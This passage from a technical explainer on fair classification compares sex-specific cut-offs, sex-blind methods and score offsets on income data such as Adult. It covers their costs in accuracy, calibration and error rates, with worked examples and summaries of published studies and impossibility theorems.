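The size differs. In the example, equalising true positive rates requires selecting, by lottery, only about 109 of the 170 women who score 0.4, and accuracy falls to 82.3%. Selecting all 170 would raise the women's rate above the men's.

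### Why hiding sex costs accuracy

Sex-blind methods use sex to train the classifier but not to classify people, which makes them look safer under discrimination law. Lipton and colleagues prove that no such method can be more accurate than sex-specific cut-offs that select the same proportion of men and the same proportion of women as it does.

The proof compares the people on whom the two methods disagree. Suppose both methods select 250 women. If the sex-blind method selects 20 women whom the cut-off excludes, it must leave out 20 whom the cut-off includes. Those left out have probabilities at or above the women's cut-off, and their replacements are at or below it, so each exchange lowers expected accuracy or leaves it unchanged. Swapping 20 women at 0.4 for 20 at 0.2, for example, loses 8 correct labels on average. The same reasoning applies to the men, so the sex-blind method can at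 best match the accuracy of the cut-offs, and if no two people share a score, it does so only by selecting exactly the same people.

This argument holds against any rival rule with the same selection rates, whether the rule is blind to sex or uses it in a more elaborate way. Sex-blind methods are the interesting case because they usually can't apply different cut-offs to women and men, so they have to change the order of people within each sex.

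Lipton and colleagues illustrate the reordering with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. A classifier trained on these records matched 96% of past decisions and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. The researchers then applied a sex-blind method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the correlation between sex and the predictions during training. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of the men's, and accuracy fell to 74%. The method raised the women's rate by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

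Most of the fall in accuracy from 0.96 to 0.74 comes from equalising the hiring rates, and about six points come from using a sex-blind method. In this simulation, experience almost determines who was hired, so any method of equalising the rates would greatly reduce accuracy. Sex-specific cut-offs, applied to candidates generated in the same way, would give an accuracy of roughly 0.80. They would also have completely avoided the harm to experienced women with short hair.

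The researchers admit that few employers would give a hiring model data on hair length, so they also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Women and men had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country, interests and test scores, predicted sex only slightly better than guessing. Even so, the sex-blind method, which was meant to help women, newly rejected 43 applicants, including 5 women, all with features more typical of men.

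The comparison of rates in the same test is stronger evidence. Before any correction, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The sex-blind method could not raise this ratio above 77.6%. Sex-specific cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and could bring it close to 100% while losing less than one further point of accuracy.

A better sex-blind method would not escape the problem. Menon and Williamson work out the most accurate rule available when sex is missing at the time of the decision, and it needs two models, one to estimate income and one to guess sex from the other features. In the notation of Zeng and colleagues, the cut-off for a person with features *x* is

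1/2 + (*λ*/2) × [P(man | *x*)/*π*<sub>m</sub> − P(woman | *x*)/*π*<sub>w</sub>]

With equal numbers of women and men and *λ* at 0.15, someone whose features give an 80% probability of being female has a cut-off of 0.41. A woman whose features give a probability of only 30% has a cut-off of 0.56, which is worse for her than no correction. So if hair were the main clue to sex, the best sex-blind rule would also favour people with long hair.

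Chen and colleagues point out that when the features reveal sex completely, the bracket takes only two values and the rule turns back into sex-specific cut-offs. The classifier then applies a different cut-off to each sex even though it doesn't take sex as an input. The features in Adult partly reveal sex, through the values "Husband" and "Wife". Lipton and colleagues add that sex-blind methods give their users a reason to collect features that predict sex, even if those features are unrelated to the outcome.

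### When the scores are poor

These results assume that each score is the true probability given every available feature, including sex. No real model achieves this, and the effect depends on the kind of error. If a model distorts the women's scores but keeps the women in the right order, the cut-off still picks the right women for any chosen selection rate. But the distortion can lead to the wrong choice between selecting more women and dropping men. Suppose the 170 women who scored 0.4 really had a 25% chance of being high earners. Selecting them would lose 85 correct labels instead of 34, so it would have been better to drop the 170 men, which would lose 68.

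If the scores also rank people in the wrong order, another method may do better. Sakata and Fukuchi retrain a model's internal features so that more people score close to the cut-offs that equality requires, and then apply sex-specific cut-offs. They tested this on Adult, COMPAS and two collections of face photographs, and summarised each method's whole trade-off between accuracy and equality in one number, where higher is better. On photographs of celebrities, their method scored 0.82, compared with 0.73 for cut-offs on ordinary scores. On Adult the figures were 0.80 and 0.79, a difference well within the variation between runs. A method that builds the fairness goal into training also beat ordinary cut-offs on two of the four datasets by this measure, though it did worse on a second measure that penalises bad settings. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes perfect scores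 and so can't guarantee that adjusting a mediocre model beats training a better one.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error rate at each size of gap, using only people's scores and group. A user can compare any method with that curve to see how much room for improvement is left. The estimate relies on the scores, so it is most trustworthy where the scores are trustworthy.

### When a group is small

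A user also has to estimate the cut-offs from a limited sample. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, study how well any method could do with a given amount of data. The error has two sources, estimating people's probabilities and estimating the cut-offs, and the larger one determines how quickly the total shrinks as the data grow. Equalising the rates may therefore add almost nothing to the difficulty of the task, or it may become the main difficulty. Their method left an average gap of 0.8 percentage points on Adult when they set the allowed gap to zero.

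Cut-offs are hardest to estimate for small groups. In the guarantee that Sharma and colleagues derive, the number of records needed can grow with 1/*π*<sup>4</sup>, where *π* is the group's share of the population, so halving that share can multiply the number by 16. This is a worst-case figure, and the problem is more pressing for small ethnic groups than for women.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

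Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which few lenders would. If approving a lower earner costs three times as much as refusing a high earner, the best cut-off without any correction is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and changing a label adds the least cost when the score is near 0.75. In the example, this cut-off selects 8% of men and 3% of women. Selecting the 50 women at 0.7 closes the gap at a cost of 10 units, where one unit is the cost of refusing a high earner. Dropping 50 of the men at 0.9 instead would cost 30 units.

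Menon and Williamson prove that the optimal rule for unequal costs again has one cut-off for each sex, so a constant offset is still optimal, but its size must be recalculated. The result requires the costs to be the same for everyone. If loans vary in size, a mistake on a large loan matters more, so no single cut-off is best for all women or for all men.

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) calls data "ideal" if the rule that minimises error is already fair, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. It calculates the smallest change that would make a dataset ideal. Adult as it stands cannot be ideal for equal selection rates, because the rates would have to match at every cut-off, and women and men would then have the same average score. When scores are true probabilities, each group's average is its base rate, and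 the base rates differ.

### More than two groups or labels

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the theory to several traits at once, such as sex and race. If the classifier can use these traits, each combination of them has its own constant cut-off. If it can't, each person's correction is a weighted sum of the probabilities that they belong to each group, as in the sex-blind rule above.

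*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) covers outcomes with more than two labels, such as income bands. The optimal rule computes an adjusted score for every band and chooses the highest, breaking ties at random. A single offset for each sex is not enough, because moving women out of the lowest band does not determine which higher band they should join.

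## How much accuracy is lost on real income data?

On the Adult data, lowering the women's cut-off until both sexes have the same selection rate reduces a typical classifier's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the recorded incomes, from about 85% to about 82%. Only 24% of the people in the data are high earners, so labelling everyone a lower earner would be right 76% of the time and would also equalise the selection rates, at zero. A trained model improves on that rule by about nine points, and lowering the women's cut-off removes about a third of that improvement.

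### Lowering the boundary for women only

These figures come from Fish and colleagues, whose shifted decision boundary is the closest early test of adding a constant to women's scores. They trained three models with no fairness goal, left the predicted labels for men unchanged, and lowered the decision boundary for women until the rates for women and men matched in the training data.

For logistic regression, the measure of confidence is the score itself. For the support vector machine, it is a person's distance from the surface that separates high and lower earners by the widest margin. For boosting, it is the weighted balance of votes from 20 simple rules that each use a single feature. Boosting adds these rules one at a time, each to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

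The shift should reduce accuracy only slightly if a model is least confident where it is most often wrong. The boosted model met this condition, as its mistakes clustered around the decision boundary. Fish and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error of such voting models after a shift. The bound hardly changes for a small shift, but it rises once the shift reaches women whom the model had confidently labelled as lower earners.

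The table shows accuracies, converted from the reported error rates and averaged over ten random splits of the data. The gap is the difference between the selection rates for men and women, in percentage points. "Random" is a deliberately crude alternative that relabels randomly chosen women as high earners.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, shifted | Accuracy, random | Gap before | Gap, shifted | Gap, random |
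|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.3% | 81.3% | 79.9% | 16.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 85.2% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 19.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Boosting | 84.7% | 81.8% | 79.2% | 18.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The men's labels never change, so the whole loss comes from the newly selected women. For logistic regression, closing 19 points of the gap means relabelling about 3,100 of the 16,192 women in the full file. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, or about 1,600 of the 48,842 labels. Wrong new labels must therefore outnumber right ones by about 1,600, which gives roughly 2,350 wrong and 750 right. About one newly selected woman in four had a recorded income above $50,000. For the support vector machine it was only about one in seven, so that model lost the most accuracy even though it had the smallest gap to close.

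Moving both cut-offs would probably have lost less accuracy. By the formula given earlier, selecting a woman with a 10% chance of a high income loses about 0.27 points of accuracy per point of gap closed, while rejecting a man with a 60% chance loses only about 0.13. The table therefore shows the accuracy lost by closing the gap without removing any man's high-income label.

This may explain why one earlier method was more accurate than the shifted models. Fish and colleagues could not get the code for earlier methods, so they compared their results with published figures. A method by Zemel and colleagues, which recodes people's features to hide their sex, had 77.0% accuracy, barely better than labelling everyone a lower earner. But a decision-tree method by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy had 84.0% accuracy, two points higher than the best shifted model, with a gap of 0.9 points. Fish and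 colleagues object that the tree's gap varied more between runs, and say that their own varied at least ten times less. Their table doesn't support a tenfold difference, since the standard deviations are 0.7 to 1.1 points for the shifted models and 1.5 points for the tree.

### Why random relabelling scores well

The random method relabels each woman whom a classifier has labelled a lower earner as a higher earner with the same probability, chosen to make the expected selection rates for women and men equal. By the same calculation as before, only about 3% of the women it added to logistic regression's selections were high earners, compared with 24% for the shift. Yet its overall accuracy was less than three percentage points below the shift's, and Fish and colleagues point out that it outperformed many earlier fairness methods on both accuracy and equality.

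The difference has little effect on overall accuracy because the relabelled women are only about 6% of the file. Even if all their new labels were wrong, the other 94% of labels would be as accurate as before. A method can therefore have a tiny gap and respectable accuracy while giving almost all its extra labels to the wrong people. Fish and colleagues compare this to closing a pay gap by giving a raise to a random group of women.

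They proposed an extra test, which they call resilience to random bias. It plants a known bias in the data and measures how well a method recovers from it:

1. Give everyone a meaningless extra feature by tossing a coin, and treat the people with one of its two values as a mock protected group.
2. Pick 20% of the true high earners in that group at random and change their labels to "lower earner".
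3. Train the classifier on the spoilt data, with whatever correction is under test.
4. Count the share of the mock group's true high earners whom the classifier labels correctly.

The mock group provides a known right answer, because the researchers know exactly which labels they changed, whereas nobody knows which real women would have earned more without discrimination. With logistic regression, the ordinary classifier found 46% of the mock group's high earners, random relabelling found 47% and the shifted boundary found 54%. With boosting, the figures were 44%, 47% and 55%. The targeted correction did better than the random one with both methods, but not by a wide margin.

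A classifier can also score 100% on this measure by labelling everyone in the mock group a high earner, because the measure counts only true high earners. Fish and colleagues use it alongside accuracy and the gap. They call it a minimum requirement because real discrimination is unlikely to affect people at random.

### Where equality costs much less

A second income dataset in the same study gives a different picture. It covers 3,653 single people from a marketing survey, and the task is to predict whether household income exceeds $25,000. The base rates of women and men differ by 9.8 points, about half the difference in Adult. The shift cut the support vector machine's gap from 5.5 points to 1.1 and left its accuracy at 73%. Boosting lost three points. (The shifted logistic regression's results for this dataset match those of the shifted boosted model on the German credit data almost digit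 for digit, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

Lipton and colleagues held accuracy fixed and measured how close to equality group-specific cut-offs could bring the selection rates. They matched the accuracy of the method by Zafar and colleagues, which does not use the protected trait when it classifies people. The table shows selection-rate ratios for Adult and four other public datasets, with half of each held back for testing.

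| Dataset | Protected trait | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blind method | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, blind method | Ratio, group cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | marital status | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | sex | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee turnover | marital status | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
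| Customer turnover | marital status | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The Adult row of the original table appears to be inconsistent about which sex comes first. In its first columns, the protected group appears to be men, who make up 66.9% of the data and have a base rate of 30.6%. The later columns list women first, with selection rates of 8% for women and 25% for men.

On Adult, the sex-blind method did not make selection rates more equal. They went from 8% and 25% to 7% and 24%, so the ratio fell slightly. Lipton and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to the method's use of correlation as a stand-in for the gap in selection rates. The gap itself is hard to optimise directly because it changes in jumps as people cross the cut-off.

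Sex-specific cut-offs raised the ratio to 52.9% (for example, 13% of women and 25% of men), closing about a third of the original gap. Accuracy matched the ordinary classifier's when rounded to whole percentages, so the actual loss could be up to about one point. Full equality would lose more accuracy, but the table doesn't show how much.

On the other four datasets, the group cut-offs reached practically full equality. The credit result is less impressive than it looks, because the cut-offs were allowed to lose eight points of accuracy, as many as the blind method had lost. On the remaining three datasets, they were allowed to lose only about one point. The gaps were already small for bank marketing (about one point) and employee turnover (about four), so few labels had to change. The customer data had a gap of 15 points, nearly as large as Adult's, and the cut-offs still closed it with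 little loss of accuracy. This is probably because the model's predictions were uncertain for many customers, which would fit its accuracy of only 80%.

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many labels must change and on the model's confidence in them. The loss is large on Adult because the gap between men and women is wide and the classifier assigns most of the women it rejects a fairly high probability of being lower earners.

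As theory predicts, closing the first part of the gap reduces accuracy less than closing the rest. On Adult, Lipton and colleagues closed a third of the gap and lost at most one percentage point of accuracy, while Fish and colleagues closed nearly all of it and lost three to four. Xian and Zhao note that accuracy tends to fall fastest near full equality, which they attribute partly to the trade-off itself and partly to estimation error. When a classifier has to infer which group people belong to, its errors can reduce accuracy more as the permitted gap shrinks. A classifier that is given each person's sex avoids this problem.

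### A larger test on newer data

Both studies used small datasets and compared few methods. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) used six datasets to test whether more elaborate methods do better than group-specific cut-offs. One of them, ACSIncome, is the modern successor to Adult. Ding and colleagues built it from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. It has about 1.6 million records, compared with Adult's 49,000.

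Their goal was equal error rates (equal true positive and false positive rates), and their groups in the census data were racial, so their results apply to women's and men's selection rates only by analogy.

The researchers trained 11,000 models. On each dataset, they combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods to make 20 algorithms, and tried 50 random settings of each. Two of the fairness methods altered the data before training, and three altered the training itself. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs for each group, varying the size of the gap that remained between groups. On every dataset, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others at every gap size, within statistical error.

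The "unprocessing" in the title is Cruz and Hardt's solution to a problem with earlier comparisons. If a neural network trained with a fairness constraint beats a logistic regression with adjusted cut-offs, the reason may be the constraint, or it may be that the neural network predicts better anyway. Cruz and Hardt took each constrained model and chose the group cut-offs that maximised its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This recovers an unconstrained classifier from the constrained one, so the quality of the underlying scores can be compared directly.

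Some fairness methods produced good scores. On three of the five census datasets, a fairness method produced the most accurate model after unprocessing, but on ACSIncome an ordinary gradient-boosted model was most accurate. Group cut-offs were still the best way to use the fairness methods' scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern models predict well enough on tables of survey answers for the theory of optimal cut-offs to hold in practice. They did not test images or text, and they could include only methods with usable software.

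The analogy with selection rates is reasonable. Equal error rates are harder to achieve with cut-offs because they can require random decisions for some groups, while equal selection rates require them only when people share a score. But the study can't be used as a measurement of how much accuracy is lost on income data when classifications are equalised between women and men.

### Changing the income line

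All the Adult figures also depend on the $50,000 line, and Ding and colleagues found that the gaps changed substantially when they moved it. If the line is zero, everyone is a high earner, and if it is above the highest income in the data, nobody is, so the difference between the base rates is 0 at both extremes. Raising the line can also shrink the gap in percentage points while making the ratio of the base rates worse. The ratio is 1 when the line is zero, but it could be 0 when the line is just below the highest income, because the few remaining high earners might all be men.

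The income cutoff also changes what an accuracy figure means. At $50,000, labelling everyone a lower earner is 76% accurate. At the median income, the same rule would be only 50% accurate, so a model with 82% accuracy would be far more useful there than on Adult. The marketing survey of single people used a lower cutoff and had a smaller gap, but it covered a different population, so we can't attribute the smaller gap entirely to the cutoff.

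### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent accuracy at full equality on Adult is 84.7%, reported in *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from the ordinary labels, then gives the favourable label to people in the protected group who narrowly missed it and removes it from people in the other group who narrowly got it. It compares every combination of changes that would equalise the rates and picks the one with the smallest loss. Choosing the people nearest the cut-off in each group amounts to giving each group its own cut-off, set separately for every batch of people.

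The 84.7% accuracy is an average over five types of classifier and five splits of the data, with a remaining gap of practically zero. Another method in the paper was 85.1% accurate but left a gap of four to five points, so closing that gap lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points. These figures can't be treated as a result about women and men, because the paper doesn't name the protected trait for Adult, which has columns for both sex and race. The paper also doesn't report the accuracy before correction.

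The same experiment shows how a poorly set offset can fail. A competing method, reject option classification, chooses a band of scores around 0.5. Within that band, it gives the favourable label to everyone in the protected group and the unfavourable label to everyone else. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, this is the same as adding 0.1 to the protected group's scores and subtracting 0.1 from the other group's. On Adult it left a gap of 6.8 points. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues found signs that it often changed too many labels and reversed the gap. The problem was probably how the software chose the band's width, since a narrower band would have changed fewer labels.

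Sakata and Fukuchi's 2026 experiment on the Adult dataset used sex as the protected attribute and equal selection rates as the fairness goal. They scored each method by the area between its results and a worst-case corner with low accuracy and a wide gap in selection rates, so higher is better. Ordinary sex-specific cut-offs scored 0.79, while three methods that build the fairness goal into training scored 0.76, 0.72 and 0.65, though the cut-offs' lead over the best of these is within the variation between runs. The difference was clearer on the measure that penalises bad settings, where lower is better and the cut-offs scored 0.25 against 0.35 to 0.48 for the others.

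The cut-offs were also far quicker to adjust. Computing them for ten trade-offs between accuracy and equality took about 0.02 seconds after training, while two rival methods needed well over 90 seconds of retraining for each trade-off. Sakata and Fukuchi report areas and curves but no accuracy at full equality. The areas can't be converted into accuracies because the researchers first rescaled the results to the range that all the methods covered.

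Sharma and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the Adult dataset, with equal selection rates as one of two goals. They compared two demographic groups, which may not be women and men. Over five runs, their curve had a lower error than three working methods at every size of gap between the groups, and it varied least between runs. A fourth method gave an even lower curve, but they explain that it computes a theoretical minimum error that real classifiers may be unable to reach.

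For the Adult dataset, the researchers had to use logistic regression scores in place of the true probabilities, so a model that predicts income better could still beat their curve.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The 84.7% from 2025 and the 82.0% from 2016 are not directly comparable, so the difference doesn't show that better methods have nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. The two numbers may not concern the same protected trait. A gap between races would differ in size from the gap between sexes, so closing it would require changing a different number of labels. Even the choice of racial groups can change the gap. On ACSIncome, Cruz and Hardt found that the largest difference in error rates for the most accurate model was 38 points with four racial groups, but 16 points with only the two largest. If both numbers do concern the same trait, the methods still differ, because Fish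 and colleagues left every man's label unchanged while the newer method could reject men. The two teams also averaged over different models.

Sharma and colleagues found that many of the methods they tested had error rates well above the lowest possible even without a fairness requirement. Part of the accuracy that such a method seems to lose by equalising classifications is therefore due to a weaker model. A method that leaves a five-point gap between the sexes can also give a misleading comparison, because it avoids the changes that reduce accuracy most. Some of the differences being compared are smaller than the rounding in Lipton and colleagues' table.

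A fair comparison applies both methods to the same scores for the same people and measures their accuracy at the same remaining gap, as Cruz and Hardt did for error rates. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by equalising also requires the accuracy of the uncorrected scores.

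## What happens to calibration and error rates?

In the five-score example, Anna is one of 170 women with a score of 0.4. The scores are calibrated, so 68 of these women, or 40%, are high earners. Adding 0.15 raises all 170 scores to 0.55, which changes the women's labels as intended. But still only 68 of them are high earners, so their new scores are no longer calibrated.

### What a shifted score means

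Every woman's score is now 15 points too high. A woman with a score of 17% has a 2% chance of a high income, and women with a score of 105% have a 90% chance. The women's average score has risen from 18.1% to 33.1%, while the share of women with a high income is still 18.1%.

If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to its number of high earners, so their average equals the group's base rate. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if women and men have different base rates, no method can give them the same average score and keep both sexes calibrated. Quantile matching therefore has the same problem as the offset, because it gives women the men's average of 32.7%, nearly 15 points above the women's base rate. The log-odds offset miscalibrates women's scores less overall, with an average of about 24.6%,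 but it still moves Anna's score to 0.55.

Sex-specific cut-offs avoid these problems because they change the rule for acting on the estimate without changing the estimate itself. With a women's cut-off of 0.35, Anna gets the same label as with the offset, but her score stays at 0.4.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a general case for keeping these two steps apart, by first estimating each person's risk as well as possible and only then choosing an acceptable level of risk. It normally favours one level for everybody, but allows that a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Setting such a policy through sex-specific cut-offs keeps it visible instead of hiding it in the estimate, as an offset does.

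The offset also removes calibration by group, which the model probably had already. According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), training without a fairness goal tends to produce scores that are calibrated by group, but with unequal selection rates and error rates.

### When someone else uses the score

The effect on calibration matters when the adjusted score goes to someone else, but it matters little if a computer only adds 0.15, compares the result with 0.5 and discards it.

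Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for each high earner it expects to reach. The altered scores for Anna's group predict 93.5 high earners, so the advertiser pays $935. It reaches 68, who are worth $680. Insurers have the same problem when they base prices on predictions, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, notes that their customers usually see only the final price. A customer overcharged because of a shifted score would be unlikely to find out.

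Reusing the altered scores can also harm the people the correction was meant to help. For example, a welfare office that used a lender's altered scores would overestimate women's incomes and turn away too many poor women.

A person who sees her own score may also be misled. Anna might apply for a larger loan because a website shows a 55% chance that she is a high earner.

Recipients who discover the offset have a reason to undo it. In the example, a man with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of a high income, and so does a woman with an altered score of 0.85. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that anyone who knows that equal scores mean different probabilities for two groups has an incentive to treat those groups differently. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) raises the same concern about judges and race. Subtracting 0.15 restores the women's scores exactly,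 provided that the recipient knows the offset and nobody has capped scores such as 1.05 at 1. It is simpler to store the unaltered scores and apply the cut-offs when making a decision.

Some suppliers of scores don't control the cut-off, because each customer chooses its own. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) alters scores so that equality holds at every cut-off, and tests the method on the Adult data by sex. The altered scores have the same average for women and men, so they can't be calibrated for both. Wei and colleagues say that their own formula doesn't enforce calibration either. A supplier has to decide whether its customers need equal rates at any cut-off or scores they can read as probabilities.

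### Who gets the wrong labels

Sex-specific cut-offs still affect error rates, because these effects depend only on the labels. In the example, 327 of the 1,000 men and 181 of the 1,000 women are high earners. The correction selects 170 more women, of whom 68 are high earners and 102 are not.

| | Men | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 250 | 80 | 250 |
| High earners among them | 191 | 62 | 130 |
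| True positive rate | 58.4% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| False positive rate | 8.8% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Precision | 76.4% | 77.5% | 52.0% |

Before the correction, the classifier correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 24 percentage points. Afterwards, it identified high-earning women more often, by 13 points. The false positive rate was also higher for men before the correction and is now higher for women, with 120 women and 59 men wrongly labelled as high earners.

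Precision was almost equal for men and women before the correction, but differs by 24 points after it. The label "high earner" is now right about three times in four for a man but only about half the time for a woman. Sex-specific cut-offs therefore preserve the meaning of the scores but not of the labels. A lender who receives only labels is in much the same position as the advertiser with the altered scores.

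Lowering the men's selection rate to 8% instead produces a similar pattern. The men's true positive rate falls to 22.0%, compared with 34.3% for women, while the men's precision rises to 90%, compared with 77.5% for women.

Precision would fall more on the Adult data, where only 10.9% of women are high earners. If a classifier selects 25% of women, at most 44% (10.9 / 25) of those selected can be high earners, even if it ranks every woman perfectly.

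### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Write *r* for a group's base rate, *q* for its selection rate and *v* for its precision. A share *qv* of the group consists of high earners whom the classifier selects, and a share *q*(1 − *v*) consists of lower earners whom it selects. Dividing by the shares of high and lower earners gives

- true positive rate = *qv* / *r*
- false positive rate = *q*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *r*)

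These follow from counting, so they hold for any classifier. For women after the correction, the first gives 0.25 × 0.52 / 0.181, or 71.8%.

When *q* is the same for both sexes, equal precision would require the women's true positive rate to be 0.327 / 0.181, or 1.81, times the men's. If the true positive rates were equal instead, the women's precision would have to be 55% of the men's. The offset in the example falls between these, with a true positive rate for women 1.23 times the men's and a precision 68% of theirs. Another method could change these two ratios, but it couldn't make both equal 1 while *q* stays the same for both sexes.

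Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate weighted by *r*, plus its false positive rate weighted by 1 − *r*. If both error rates are the same for women and men, then

*q*<sub>m</sub> − *q*<sub>w</sub> = (*r*<sub>m</sub> − *r*<sub>w</sub>) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal, or if the classifier selects high earners and lower earners equally often, which makes it useless for predicting income. If women had the men's two error rates from the table, the selection rates would still differ by 0.146 × 0.496, or about 7 percentage points. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses this pair of criteria starting from equal error rates, and then from equal selection rates.

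### What the two impossibility results prove

The two best-known theorems in this area concern calibration and error rates, not selection rates. Both grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, which gives criminal defendants risk scores. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly classified black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. The theorems show that both claims could be true at once.

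Kleinberg and colleagues work with scores. They ask for three things:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. High earners have the same average score in both groups.
3. Lower earners have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't have it. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts predict everyone's outcome with certainty.

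The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of high earners and *x* the average score of lower earners. By the second and third conditions, these are the same for women and men. By the first, each group's overall average is its base rate, so (1 − *r*)*x* + *ry* = *r*, which rearranges to

*x* = (*r* / (1 − *r*)) × (1 − *y*)

For the men in the example, *x* = 0.486 × (1 − *y*), and for the women, *x* = 0.221 × (1 − *y*). Both equations hold only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but is useless for distinguishing people by income.

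The example's original scores are calibrated, so they cannot also have equal averages for men and women in both income groups. High-earning men average 0.58 and high-earning women 0.47, while lower-earning men average 0.20 and lower-earning women 0.12. Adding 0.15 to the women's scores raises their averages to 0.62 and 0.27, above the men's in both groups, and makes the women's scores uncalibrated.

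The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, whether or not it uses sex. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, works with labels at a chosen cut-off. Dividing one of the two counting formulas above by the other removes the selection rate and leaves her equation:

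false positive rate = (*r* / (1 − *r*)) × ((1 − *v*) / *v*) × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. The uncorrected classifier in the example is close to this case, with nearly the same precision for women and men but very different error rates.

Her equation also allows an exception when precision is 100%, even if base rates differ. The middle factor is then zero and nobody is wrongly labelled a high earner, so the true positive rates can be equal. This condition is less demanding than the perfect prediction in the other theorem, because the classifier may still miss many high earners.

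Chouldechova used COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The scores were roughly calibrated, and precision was roughly equal for the two groups at cut-offs of 4 or above on the ten-point scale. With similar precision but different reoffending rates, the groups had to have different error rates. She did not pursue equal selection rates in this setting because she found them hard to justify, though she thought they suited hiring and admissions.

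She also warns against treating calibration and equal precision as the same thing. Calibration concerns the people at each score, while precision averages over everyone above the cut-off, where the two groups' scores may be spread differently. This is why the calibrated scores in the example gave precision of 77.5% and 76.4%.

### Withholding information at random

Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of the conflict remains when calibrated scores need to equalise only one kind of error. They measured errors on the scores themselves. A group's generalised false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of its high earners. In the example, this rate is 53% for women and 42% for men.

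Their method makes the better-served group's scores worse. It picks some men at random, ignores everything known about them and gives each the men's base rate as a score. Calibration survives, because a randomly chosen set of men contains the base rate's share of high earners. The required share of men is

(0.535 − 0.418) / (0.673 − 0.418) ≈ 0.46

where 0.673 is the rate that would result from treating every man this way. So 46% of the men get a score of 0.327, whatever their schooling or occupation. No woman's score improves. A man at 0.9 has nearly an even chance of losing his favourable label, and the men's selection rate falls from 25% to about 14%. The difference between the average scores of lower-earning men and women grows from 8.5 points to about 14.

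Pleiss and colleagues saw the same side effect when they ran the method on the Adult data, grouped by sex. They chose to equalise false negatives because a recruiter might underestimate women's salaries. The method did this and kept the scores calibrated, but it widened the gap in false positives. The method of Hardt and colleagues roughly equalised both error rates but lost calibration for women.

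Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if the original calibrated scores can't be improved, no other calibrated method achieves the same equality with fewer errors than the random step. They also prove that equalising a second, different measure of error requires perfect prediction. Sometimes even one measure can't be equalised without losing calibration. On COMPAS, matching the false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants worse than giving them all their base rate. On a heart disease dataset, with middle-aged and older adults as the groups, the method changed almost nothing because the chosen measure of error was already similar for both. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to settle for a weakened form of both.

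### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cut-off

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict in the theorems by requiring calibration for the scores and equal error rates only for the labels. This makes the two requirements easier to meet together. Kleinberg and colleagues apply both to the scores, and Chouldechova compares precision and error rates for the same labels.

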